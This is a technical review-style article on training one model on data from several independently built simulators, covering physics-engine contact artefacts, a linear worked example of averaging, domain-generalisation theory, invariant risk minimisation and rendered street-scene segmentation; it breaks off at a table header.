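# Training on several independent simulators to improve generalisation beyond any one of them

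## Simulators, their artefacts and the idea of training on several

Training on several simulators is a machine-learning technique in which developers train one model on data from two or more simulators built by different teams, in the hope that the model will then work outside all of them. A simulator is a program that generates data from assumed rules. A physics engine computes how a robot's body moves when its motors push, a renderer draws a street scene from a three-dimensional model, a galaxy-formation code evolves gas and stars, and a language model can play the customer in a practice conversation. Models in robotics, computer vision, cosmology, particle physics and climate science learn from such data, but in every case the assumed rules differ somewhat from those of the real world.

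Robotics shows most clearly why people accept that difficulty. Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, note that this often takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, and that random trial and error can be dangerous on physical hardware. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used about 100 million samples to teach a robot arm to push a puck across a table. At 25 decisions a second, a physical arm would need about 46 days of continuous operation to collect that many. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in about eight hours.

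The reality gap is the loss of performance when a model trained in simulation is applied to real data. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines it as G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π), for a controller π and a score ψ on which higher is better. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) traces the gap to three kinds of error: omitted physical phenomena, badly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous time into steps. Some of these errors only add noise. Others produce simulator artefacts, which are regularities in one simulator's data that come from how it was built and do not hold in reality, and a model can learn them.

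### An example: how feet slip in a physics engine

When a robot's foot stands on a floor, three laws determine the force between them. The floor can push but not pull, and only while the two touch. Friction cannot exceed the pressing force times a friction coefficient μ, and below that limit the foot stays exactly where it is. Once the foot slides, friction acts directly against the motion. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) reports no known polynomial-time algorithm for solving the resulting equations. An engine has to solve them hundreds of times per simulated second, so most engines solve an easier problem instead.

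Simulators simplify contact physics in different ways. For *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) rewrote the main contact models in a single code base so that nothing else would differ between them. One family of models, found in the engines ODE, Bullet and DART, replaces the round cone of permitted friction forces with a four-sided pyramid. This biases friction towards the pyramid's corners, so a cube sent sliding straight ahead drifts sideways. MuJoCo, which is widely used in robot learning, and Drake keep the round cone but drop a correction term from the contact law. RaiSim partly makes up for that omission, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion.

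Let λ be the normal force between two surfaces, c the speed at which they separate, v their sliding speed and μ the friction coefficient. The exact law requires λc = 0, so there can be a force only when the surfaces are not separating. Without the correction term, the condition for a sliding contact becomes λ(c − μv) = 0, so an object that slides while pressing on the floor must also rise from it at speed μv. It ends up sliding above the floor at a height of μv times the time step, which is one millimetre for a time step of two milliseconds, μ = 1 and a sliding speed of half a metre per second.

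Creep is a separate artefact in which feet that should be standing still slowly slip. Engines of the MuJoCo type also soften the contact to get a unique and stable answer, so friction grows smoothly with slipping speed instead of switching on at full strength. A foot must therefore keep slipping a little to resist a steady sideways load. MuJoCo's documentation describes this slippage as "by design". Users can reduce it by raising one setting, or remove it with an additional solver that takes extra computing time and leaves the engine unable to calculate forces from motion.

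MuJoCo's developers also defend the choice in its *Computation* chapter, arguing that hard-contact and softened models both approximate reality, each with its own strengths, and that real robot feet and fingertips are usually soft. An object resting on a soft surface does rise slightly as it starts to slide. Le Lidec and colleagues call the added softness a numerical trick with no physical purpose, because its size is chosen to make the equations easier and isn't measured from any material. Which view is right could depend on the robot's feet.

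### How a model comes to rely on an artefact

Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score in the simulator. For example, a humanoid might learn to turn on the spot in an engine where feet slide slowly under load. It can score well by twisting its hips and letting its planted feet drift round, and nothing in training shows that the drift is a simulator error. On a real floor, the robot would trip because its feet would stick.

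Peng and colleagues cite earlier observations of controllers exploiting idiosyncrasies of a simulator to produce behaviour that is infeasible in the real world. Muratore and colleagues describe a hypothesis from the roboticist Sylvain Koos and co-workers that the solutions which score best in simulation often do so because they depend on phenomena the simulator models poorly. If that is right, optimising harder in simulation can widen the gap between simulated and real performance.

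Machine-learning practitioners usually check for overfitting by testing a model on data held out from training. This does not reveal overfitting to a simulator's artefacts if the held-out data come from the same simulator, because they contain the same artefacts. Tobin and colleagues held out data in this way, and their object detector was still wrong by about 1.5 cm on real photographs, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones.

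How much damage an artefact does depends on whether the task triggers it. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for a four-legged robot, a planner with no learning, under several contact models. On flat ground with good grip, the feet mostly did not slip, and the choice of model hardly mattered. On bumpy, slippery ground, the robot's speed soon differed between models.

### Three remedies

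The most direct remedy is to make the one simulator more accurate. Engineers can measure the real machine and tune the simulator's settings to match, or they can improve the solver. Beker and colleagues describe a method that solves the easy problem repeatedly, updating the dropped correction term each time. When it converges, the solution satisfies the exact contact law. *CLASH* (2026) instead treats the engine's output as a useful first guess and corrects it with real data. However, Tobin and colleagues list effects that the simulators of their day left out, including bending parts, play between gears, and wear. Le Lidec and colleagues found no contact solver that was accurate, robust and fast at once. Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that greater accuracy alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality.

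Parameter randomisation, which much of the literature calls domain randomisation, varies a simulator's settings during training without making the simulator more accurate. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a robot. Its current form dates from two 2017 papers.

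Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate simple solids, such as cones and cubes, on a table from one camera image. They used only crude pictures from MuJoCo's built-in renderer, randomising the camera positions, lights and distracting objects, and covering surfaces in unrealistic random colours, gradients and checks. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might look to the networks like one more variation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

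Peng and colleagues did the same for motion. At the start of each simulated attempt they drew new values for 95 quantities, including the masses of the arm's links, the friction of the puck and the height of the table, and trained the controller to do well on average over the draws. On the real arm, a network with memory trained this way succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials. Among networks without memory, randomisation had a large effect, raising success from none of 10 trials to 67 percent of 12. The 89 percent is often compared with the zero, but that difference also reflects the addition of memory.

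Randomisation cannot change a simulator's equations. A simulator computes the next state of the world as a function F of the present state, the action and a list of settings, and randomisation varies only the settings. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that however widely a developer randomises a physics engine, its contact solver, time-stepping rule and motor model stay the same. For example, the floating object described above has a height of μv times the time step. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. At a given speed, that range would change the height fifty-fold but never bring it to zero.

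Randomisation can still help against artefacts. If the settings vary enough, a behaviour that depends on a precise amount of creep will fail on many draws and training will remove it, but one that works with any nonzero amount of creep will survive.

Pooled training targets F itself by training one model on data from several simulators without telling it which simulator each example came from. The hip-twisting humanoid would fall over in any engine where its feet do not creep, so training in both kinds of engine would push a controller towards lifting its feet. Engines differ enough for this to matter, and Muratore and colleagues mention notable differences that appeared when they moved a controller from the engine Vortex to Bullet and back. Whether the artefacts cancel depends on how the simulators' errors are distributed around the truth. Separate teams can make the same mistake. For example,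 Drake and MuJoCo drop the same term from the contact law, so every sliding object would rise from the floor in a mixture of the two. An error that all the simulators in a mixture make in the same direction is a shared bias, and adding data from those simulators does not remove it.

### What a convincing experiment needs

Suppose a model trained on three simulators beats a model trained on one. Several things besides the mixing could explain that, and five controls deal with most of them:

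- a comparison with the best single simulator;
- the same total amount of data for every model;
- a parameter-randomised baseline;
- several random seeds;
- a test on a held-out simulator and on reality.

The measured gain from training on several simulators can depend heavily on which single simulator is used for comparison. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid controllers in IsaacSim, IsaacGym and Genesis, and tested them in MuJoCo. Their headline gain from combining simulators is 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim alone, which had a 3.6 percent success rate. IsaacGym alone reached 50 percent, which reduces the gain to 6.4 points. The best single simulator is a harsh standard, because developers often cannot know in advance which one it will be, and protection against a bad choice has some value. But if a mixture only matches its best simulator, the result shows no benefit beyond including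 that simulator.

A fair comparison between training on one simulator and training on three uses the same total amount of data, because three full training sets contain three times as much data, and more data usually helps by itself. Tobin and colleagues separated the effect of variety from that of quantity by holding the number of training examples at 10,000 and varying only the number of random textures. The detector became much worse below 1,000 textures, which shows that variety mattered even when the amount of data was fixed. The equivalent test for pooled training takes a third of the examples from each of three simulators.

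The parameter-randomised baseline tests whether pooling simulators is worth the extra work. Randomisation needs one engine, while pooling needs several that use the same conventions for joint angles and units of force. If a well-tuned randomised simulator does as well, there is little reason to build the mixture. Lei and colleagues included such a baseline for one motion, while their main comparison covered fourteen.

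The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the chance events of training, and runs that differ only in their seed can produce controllers of quite different quality. Peng and colleagues therefore trained four copies of each network. Lei and colleagues do not report the variation between seeds, which matters little for a gain of 52.8 points but makes a gain of 6.4 points harder to interpret.

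A held-out simulator test measures a model on a simulator that supplied none of its training data. The test is cheap and repeatable, poses no risk to hardware, and allows thousands of trials, whereas Peng and colleagues ran between 10 and 28 per controller on the real arm. Unlike a test on data set aside from the training simulators, it also detects reliance on artefacts peculiar to those simulators.

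Testing on a held-out simulator is still a stand-in for testing in reality, because that simulator has artefacts of its own. When MuJoCo is the test, a controller can score lower for failing to cope with a slow slippage of the feet that a real floor would not produce. The builders of the held-out simulator also tended to leave out the same things as the builders of the training simulators, because they read the same textbooks and faced the same limits on computing time. Play between gears, for instance, appears in a MuJoCo robot only if the user models it with an extra joint. A bias that the held-out simulator shares with the training simulators will even raise the score.

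A test on a real robot is therefore essential, and it needs the other controls too. Lei and colleagues ran their pooled controllers on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and the robot performed the motions without further training. Pooled training was evidently good enough for that robot, but training on one engine might have been too, because they did not test a controller trained that way.

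## When averaging over simulators removes an artefact, and when it does not

Pooled training works by averaging, and a small linear example shows exactly what averaging does to an artefact. Suppose a model has to estimate y, the distance to an object, from two measurements. One is the object's apparent size, x1, which carries real information about distance. The other is its brightness, x2, which each renderer links to distance through its own fog and lighting rules. In standardised units, simulator k generates

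y ~ N(0, 1)

x1 = y + noise of variance s²

x2 = a_k·y + noise of variance t²

Here a_k is the strength of the artefact in simulator k. When a_k = 1, distant objects look brighter, and when a_k = −1 they look darker. In the real world of this example, brightness is unrelated to distance, so a = 0, and a model that relies on x2 will make errors there.

### A linear model

Take a linear model that predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, with the weights that minimise the mean squared error on the pooled data. Only two facts about the mixture affect those weights: the mean ā of the a_k and their variance v. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives

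(1 + s²)·w1 + ā·w2 = 1

ā·w1 + (ā² + v + t²)·w2 = ā

and, with D = (1 + s²)(ā² + v + t²) − ā², the solution is

w1 = (v + t²)/D and w2 = s²·ā/D.

As long as size is an imperfect guide to distance (s² > 0), the artefact's weight is zero only if ā is zero. If the simulators' errors lean to one side on average, some of the artefact stays in the model, however much the simulators disagree. The ratio of the weights is w2/w1 = s²ā/(v + t²), so the model relies more on the artefact when the true feature is noisier and less when the simulators disagree more.

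In the table, s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, so brightness is much less noisy than size in any simulator with a = 1. In reality, the best possible error is 0.50, which comes from using size alone. Always guessing the average distance gives an error of 1.

| Training simulators | Weight on the artefact | Error in the training simulators | Error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, a = 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
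| One, with a randomised between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Two, a = 1 and 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Two, a = 1 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Two, a = 3 and −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Two, a = 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on the pair with a = 1 and −1 removes the artefact completely, but training on the pair with a = 1 and 0.5 does not, because both renderers make distant objects brighter. With this second pair, the artefact weight is slightly higher than after training on one simulator. The error still falls from 0.92 to 0.77, because the disagreement between the two renderers makes brightness less reliable and the model gives size more weight. Randomising a within one simulator has the same limited effect if the range never reaches zero.

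Wide disagreement between simulators can compensate for a nonzero mean. The pair with a = 3 and −1.5 and the pair with a = 1 and 0.5 both have a mean of 0.75, but the first has 81 times the variance, and training on it gives an error in reality within 0.002 of the best possible. With two simulators, though, the variance can exceed ā² only if they err in opposite directions.

Adding simulators helps if their errors are independent and average to zero. The mean of K such simulators typically lies about σ/√K from the truth, where σ is the standard deviation of one simulator's error, so eight simulators leave about half the offset that two do. Simulators that share code, as many climate models do, do not have independent errors, and their mean converges more slowly or to the wrong value. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the simulators share. Since the weights depend only on ā and v,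 infinitely many simulators whose a_k have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 would give the same model as the pair with a = 1 and 0, and the same error of 0.56.

For the simulators' errors to cancel, they must be centred on the true value, which need not be zero. Suppose that brightness really rises with distance, with a = 0.5, and that one simulator has a = 0 and the other a = 1. A model trained on either alone has an error in reality of 0.50 or 0.33, and a model trained on both has an error of 0.30. The best possible error is 0.22. The mixture doesn't reach it because the simulators' disagreement makes the model give brightness too little weight.

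Pooling also needs a true feature that the model can use once the artefact is gone. With the pair a = 1 and −1, the error in reality is s²/(1 + s²). If size is a poor guide to distance, say s² = 9, the error is 0.90, so the pooled model no longer relies on the artefact but can barely predict distance. The size measurement must also mean the same thing in every simulator and in reality, which the example assumes.

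Even when mixing works, it increases the error inside the original simulator, from 0.08 for the single-simulator model to 0.50 for the model that ignores brightness. This increase does not matter if the artefact is false. But if the simulator with a = 1 were the accurate one, adding the simulator with a = −1 would cause the same increase in reality. A developer who has good grounds for trusting one simulator may reasonably train on it alone.

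### A model that can tell the simulators apart

A neural network is not restricted to one fixed weight for brightness, and this changes the result. Let f_k(x) be the best prediction for an input x that is known to come from simulator k, and p(k|x) the probability that x came from simulator k. Under squared error, the best prediction from pooled data is the expected value of y given x. By the law of total expectation this is

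f(x) = Σ_k p(k|x)·f_k(x).

A flexible model therefore averages the simulators' rules only when an input x could plausibly have come from more than one of them. When x clearly came from simulator k, p(k|x) is close to one, and the model applies that simulator's rule, including its artefact.

In the pair with a = 1 and −1, neither measurement gives the simulator away by itself, since x1 and x2 each have the same distribution in both. Their combination does. When size and brightness point the same way, the example probably came from the simulator with a = 1. The exact probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x1·x2/0.6)), and putting it into the formula gives

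f(x) = x1/12 + (5/6)·x2·tanh(x1·x2/1.2).

This predictor uses brightness to estimate how far y is from its average and size to estimate whether y is above or below it. By numerical integration, its error is about 0.31 in the two training simulators, against 0.50 for the linear model, so training favours it. In reality, its error is about 0.77, while the linear model's is still 0.50. Training on the mixture removes the artefact completely from the linear model but leaves much of it in the flexible one.

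The result is worse if the inputs contain a clear signature of the simulator, such as a characteristic texture. The network can then identify the simulator every time and apply that simulator's rule, so its training error falls to 0.08. On real inputs, it applies whichever of the two rules its signature detector happens to select. Both rules have an error of 0.92 there, the same as after training on one simulator alone.

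Networks can be good at identifying which simulator produced their data. In *Learning From Simulators*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) trained a network to tell which of two epidemic models had produced a curve of infections. In the standard model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and the other model adds a stage for people who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious. From 100 noisy time steps, the network chose the wrong model about 4 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for a classical statistical test. They present this as a strength, since scientists want to know which mechanism is at work. In pooled training, the same ability stops the simulators' artefacts from cancelling.

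If every simulator has the same rule for getting from x to y, all the f_k are equal and it doesn't matter whether the model can tell the simulators apart. For instance, two renderers might draw cars in different styles but agree on what counts as a car. Identifying the simulator is harmful when the artefact changes the rule itself, as brightness does above. The model's capacity also matters, because a model too simple to identify the simulator has to average over the simulators. This is why the linear model did better in reality than the flexible one.

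Identification is desirable in *multiple-source adaptation*, the problem of combining predictors that each work on one source of data. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) proved in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* that mixing the predictors' outputs in fixed proportions fails even on very simple problems. Their solution weights each predictor by how likely the input is under its source, which is close to the formula above. *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (2022) derives the same identity and traces the idea to Yishay Mansour and co-workers. In an artificial test in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012), this weighting selected the suitable predictor for each point based on the quadrant it fell in.

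Hoffman and colleagues' main guarantee covers targets that are mixtures of the sources. A speech recogniser for a whole population meets that condition if it has a predictor for each group of speakers, because every new speaker belongs to one of the groups. Reality is not usually a mixture of simulators. For example, no real photograph came from either renderer. Hoffman and colleagues extend the guarantee to targets outside the mixtures, but it weakens as the target moves away from them. A theorem about robot controllers has a similar condition, stated in terms of the convex hull of the training simulators.

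### Simulators as a prior

Dudley and Eisenberg give the most direct theory of learning from simulated data. They treat a simulator as a procedure that draws hidden settings θ from a distribution P(θ), runs a mechanism with those settings, and adds the noise and gaps of real measurements. The settings may include the choice of mechanism. A network trained on the output with squared error converges to the expected answer given the input, averaged over all settings in proportion to how well they explain that input. This is a Bayesian prediction with the simulator as the prior. The formula for pooled training is the special case in which θ includes the label k and each simulator's share of the training data is its prior probability.

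On this reading, a developer who pools three physics engines in equal parts assumes that one of them is exactly right, with a probability of one third for each. Under that assumption, it is sensible to infer which engine produced the data and use its rule, as Bayesian prediction does. The problem is the assumption, since the developer usually thinks all three engines are wrong.

Their first theorem bounds the gap between the trained network and the best predictor under the simulator. One part of the gap depends on whether the network can represent that predictor, and another shrinks as the number of simulated examples grows. In one experiment they trained a network on up to ten million simulated trajectories to recover two hidden growth rates. Its estimates came steadily closer to a direct numerical estimate of the Bayesian answer, and ended up closer to the true rates than that estimate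 was. So with a fast simulator and a large network, it is reasonable to expect pooled training to end near f(x), including the part that identifies the simulator.

Their second theorem deals with reality. For a loss that never exceeds L_max,

excess error in reality ≤ excess error in simulation + 2·L_max·Δ_TV,

where excess error means error beyond the best achievable in that setting. Δ_TV is the total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution, the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. More simulated data can shrink the first term but has no effect on the second.

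The theorem implies that a mixture's distance from reality is never greater than the average of its members' distances, and it can be smaller than all of them. For example, if two simulators each produce a different half of what happens in the world, each is at distance 0.5 from reality, while their equal mixture is at distance 0. But a mixture can also be further from reality than its best member, as in the linear example.

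The bound is often too loose to use. If some detail always distinguishes simulated from real inputs, such as a camera's noise pattern, Δ_TV equals 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Δ_TV also counts differences that don't affect the task. Dudley and Eisenberg say the distance is generally unobservable and suggest estimating parts of it, for example by comparing simulated and measured reporting delays.

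They describe four kinds of mismatch that behave differently:

- If the simulator has the right mechanisms but slightly wrong frequencies, the penalty is moderate and the network should cope.
- If it contains many irrelevant mechanisms, the penalty is small but the task is harder to learn, so the error in simulation rises.
- If it leaves out noise or variation that the world has, the network does well in simulation and badly outside it.
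- If it lacks an essential mechanism, neither more data nor a different prior helps, and developers have to add the mechanism.

The second and fourth cases illustrate the arguments for and against pooling. Each added simulator may supply a mechanism that the others lack, but it also makes the task harder. Dudley and Eisenberg think the added breadth is usually worth the difficulty, because a network trained on many mechanisms can learn which of them matter in each case. They cite their own group's forecasts for early COVID-19, which had nearly three times the skill of the median model of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without any real training data. But that comparison is weak evidence of how much the variety of mechanisms contributed.

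Their mismatch experiment tests the second theorem. They trained a network to predict the next state of one linear system, then tested it on systems whose matrix they had shifted by a controlled amount in a random direction. The error rose smoothly with the size of the shift and stayed below the theoretical limits. All the training data came from a single system with a fixed matrix, so the experiment doesn't show how a network trained on pooled data from separately built simulators would behave.

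### The number of simulators

Statisticians study the same problem under the name *domain generalisation*, in which a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then work on a new one. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, assume that every domain, including the new one, is drawn at random from the same distribution over domains. Their motivating example is blood analysis, where each patient is a domain with a somewhat different distribution of cells, and the model must work on the next patient. They prove that their method's error approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow.

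Unlike a model trained on pooled data, the predictor of Blanchard and colleagues receives the whole unlabelled batch from the new domain along with the input to be labelled, and learns how the right rule changes with the distribution of the inputs. This would work very well in the linear example. The covariance between size and brightness in simulator k equals a_k, so a batch of unlabelled real data with covariance zero would show that brightness is useless. A model that had learned this link from enough simulators could keep its error of 0.08 where a = 1 and still achieve an error of 0.50 in reality. The link must also hold in reality, which it does here by construction. They report better results than simple pooling on one synthetic and three real datasets. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that earlier work had left open when the approach helps and how to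 notice that it has failed.

This theory depends on the assumption that the new domain comes from the same source as the training domains. That is plausible when the domains are patients. When they are simulators, it means that reality is like another simulator written by the same population of programmers. Physics engines share omissions, which is a reason to doubt this.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, keep the assumption and ask how many domains a learner must see. Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every subset, some model in the class does well on the subset and badly on the rest. With n training domains, the trained model fails on a fraction of new domains that is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound shows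 that no method can do much better in general. If the domains are all very similar, d is 1. For richer families, d can be as large as the model class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, times a logarithm. To fail on fewer than one new domain in twenty, a learner needs on the order of 20·d domains, but most developers have two to five simulators.

Dwork and colleagues also show that plain pooling can pick the wrong model. If one model has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has no error on half of the domains and 0.5 on the rest, pooling selects the second because its average error is only 0.25, even though it does badly on half of the domains. They therefore minimise the error on the worst training domain instead of the average. This protects against a model that does badly on one simulator in order to do better on the others, but not against a bias that all the simulators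 share. For the pair with a = 1 and 0.5, minimising the worse of the two errors lowers the linear model's error in reality only from 0.77 to about 0.76, since brightness helps in both simulators.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a lower limit on the number of examples per domain of the form A/E + B, where E is the number of domains and A and B depend on the accuracy wanted and the flexibility of the model. Adding domains reduces the examples needed from each, but only down to B. Simulated data are often easy to generate, so this minimum will seldom be the obstacle. Zheng's bound on the error in new domains also contains a term for the average distance between the training domains and the new ones. Adding domains or examples does not remove this term, and Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term" without access to the new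 domain.

Zheng also summarises a 2026 result by Zheng and Teng that a few domains can suffice if they differ enough from one another. The pair with a = 3 and −1.5 in the linear example is consistent with this, but the example also shows that the values of a have to fall on both sides of the truth. The pair with a = 3 and 1 has a variance of 1, sixteen times that of the pair with a = 1 and 0.5, but it also has a larger mean, and its error in reality is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the other pair.

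Experiments on toy problems suggest that the number of training domains needed is not small, even when everything else is favourable. In *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), a model trained on variants of a simple two-dimensional classification task had a test error below 10 percent with 20 training domains and consistently below 5 percent with more than 50. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes the usual condition of sufficient and diverse training domains as impractical, and any guarantee that depends on it as weak.

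A large dataset from one domain may not substitute for data from several. Size alone might have explained the success of models trained on very large web collections. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this possibility with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It divided a web collection into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, and trained CLIP on only one kind. Performance on the other kind fell to roughly the level of models trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection.

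### Looking for invariance instead of averaging

Pooled training discards the record of which simulator produced each example, but several methods use it. The best known is *invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and co-workers proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation of the input on which the same final predictor is optimal for every simulator. Brightness should fail this test because its best weight differs between simulators, and size should pass. Cosmologists have tried a different method on galaxy-formation codes, an invariance penalty that erases information about the simulator, with the same aim of generalising beyond the training simulators.

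In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor, which uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Their model has a label y of +1 or −1, a set of these invariant features, and d_e environmental features whose relation to y differs between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so only the number of environments, E, matters. If the inputs are a linear function of the features, the method finds the right predictor when E is greater than d_e. When E is d_e or less, a predictor that uses the environmental features satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower training error, so the method selects it.

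A weighted combination of d_e artefacts has d_e weights to choose. Each training environment adds one equation, which requires the combination to have the same relation to the label there as elsewhere. If there are at least as many weights as equations, a solution exists, and the combination looks as stable across the training environments as a real feature. Three simulators can therefore expose at most two independent artefacts, while rendered images may easily contain hundreds.

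The same count explains why artefacts are harder to cancel in pooled training when there are more of them. With many artefacts, ā is a list of means, which must all be near zero at once. With three simulators, this can happen by luck for one artefact, but is very unlikely for a hundred.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues are more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that behaves like the correct one near the training environments and like one trained by plain pooling everywhere else. The method gives this predictor almost the same penalty as the correct one. If an artefact's relation to the label reverses in the new environment, the constructed predictor can be wrong almost every time. The method works if the training environments roughly cover all the possible ones, but in that case they would expect plain pooling to do just as well.

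Later work has mostly added conditions on when invariant risk minimisation works. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that a common linear version can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments. It also gives a simple setting in which the method picks an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, emphasises that the method needs spurious correlations to vary between environments while the true relationship stays fixed. It tests this with training sets that deliberately vary the strength of each false cue. Developers who pool existing simulators cannot control this variation, and a bias the simulators share is a false cue that does not vary enough for the method to work.

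### Plain pooling as a baseline

Because the theory depends on so many conditions, the methods also need to be compared in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image collections that each contain several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. The study held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and compared nine methods under the same conditions. To separate real differences from luck, it gave every method 20 random choices of settings and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

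Plain pooling, which this literature calls empirical risk minimisation, reached an average accuracy of 67.0 percent on the unseen domains. The best method, which also matches the statistics of the network's features across domains, reached 67.2, and invariant risk minimisation 66.0. No method beat pooling by more than one point on average under any of three ways of choosing the settings. Pooling also outperformed the published results of earlier methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning. In *ERM++* (2023), plain pooling with more tuning outperformed both the earlier baselines and all the recent methods on DomainBed.

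DomainBed favours pooling more than many mixtures of simulators would. In six of its seven collections, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for a given image, so the f_k are nearly equal and telling the domains apart does not hurt a network's accuracy. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label depends on the domain, much like brightness in the linear example. There, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2 percent accuracy against 58.5 for pooling with settings chosen on data from the test domain, but both methods scored about 52 percent with settings chosen on data from the training domains. For simulators, the test domain corresponds to the real world, so invariant risk minimisation could reduce the artefact, but a developer would need some real data to find the settings that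 make it work.

Researchers disagree about how to choose settings without real data. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the error on unseen domains by a measure of the model's complexity and conclude that most of the differences between methods come from a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommend plain pooling with regularisation, a penalty on complexity, and setting the strength of the penalty by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it. Their preference for simpler models fits the linear example, in which only the less flexible model generalised. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, got better results across several datasets and methods by choosing settings on held-out data from all the training domains. With three simulators, leaving one out means tuning on models trained on only two, and a setting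 that suits two simulators may not suit three.

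## Street scenes: training on rendered images and testing on real photographs

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars use it to work out where they can drive and what is in the way. It is a good test case for pooled training because several teams have independently built street renderers and others have labelled large collections of real street photographs. A network can therefore be trained only on rendered images and tested on real ones.

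Researchers train on rendered images because labelling them takes people almost no time. *Playing for Data* (2016) reports that people need 60 to 90 minutes to label one street photograph well, whereas a rendering program can output the class of each pixel along with its colour. The paper introduced GTA5, a set of about 25,000 labelled images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Labelling them by hand at 90 minutes each would take more than 37,000 hours.

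The standard score is the intersection over union. For one class it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number of the class's pixels that it misses. If a network marks 100 pixels as bus, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20, the score is 80/120, or 67 percent. The mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this over 19 classes. Every class has the same weight, however few pixels it covers, so raising one rare class from 20 to 60 percent adds about two points.

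The networks are usually tested on three collections of real photographs. Cityscapes comes mostly from German cities, BDD100K from the United States, and Mapillary from around the world and many kinds of camera. Training uses no labels from any of them.

### GTA5 and SYNTHIA

The other standard source is SYNTHIA, which Ros, Sellart and colleagues rendered from a virtual city they built in the game engine Unity (*The SYNTHIA Dataset*, 2016). Most later work uses a set of 9,400 images from the same simulator.

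GTA5 and SYNTHIA have different artefacts. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), a review, describes GTA5 as having high visual quality and showing American-style streets, similar to California's, from a car. SYNTHIA has European-style towns and cruder images, but more varied light and weather, including snow. For SYNTHIA, Ros and colleagues moved cameras randomly through the city at a height of 1.5 to 2 metres. SYNTHIA has only 16 of the 19 classes, so a network trained on both datasets learns the other three from GTA5 alone.

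Pooling should help with some of these differences. For example, a network trained on both sets cannot rely on every building looking Californian. But pooling different camera positions could hurt. Cityscapes and BDD100K photographs are taken from cars, and GTA5 images show the same viewpoint, so the road usually fills the bottom of the picture. A network can use that cue, and SYNTHIA's free-moving cameras may weaken it.

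The two sources also share a bias that pooling them cannot remove. *All for One, and One for All* (Gómez, Silva and colleagues, 2023) classes both among datasets that trade realism for speed, because real-time game engines only approximate reflections, shadows and indirect light.

### Early results from adding SYNTHIA

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNet*, trained the same network on GTA5 alone and on GTA5 merged with SYNTHIA. They also tested selective whitening. Correlations between a network's internal features carry much of an image's style, so they penalised the correlations that changed between each image and a copy with altered colours and blur.

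*LASA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for other methods in both settings. Two of them, SHADE and TLDR, also try to reduce reliance on style: SHADE generates new styles inside the network, and TLDR keeps the network's texture statistics close to those of a network trained on real photographs. Each table cell gives the mIoU after training on GTA5 alone, then after adding SYNTHIA.

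| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
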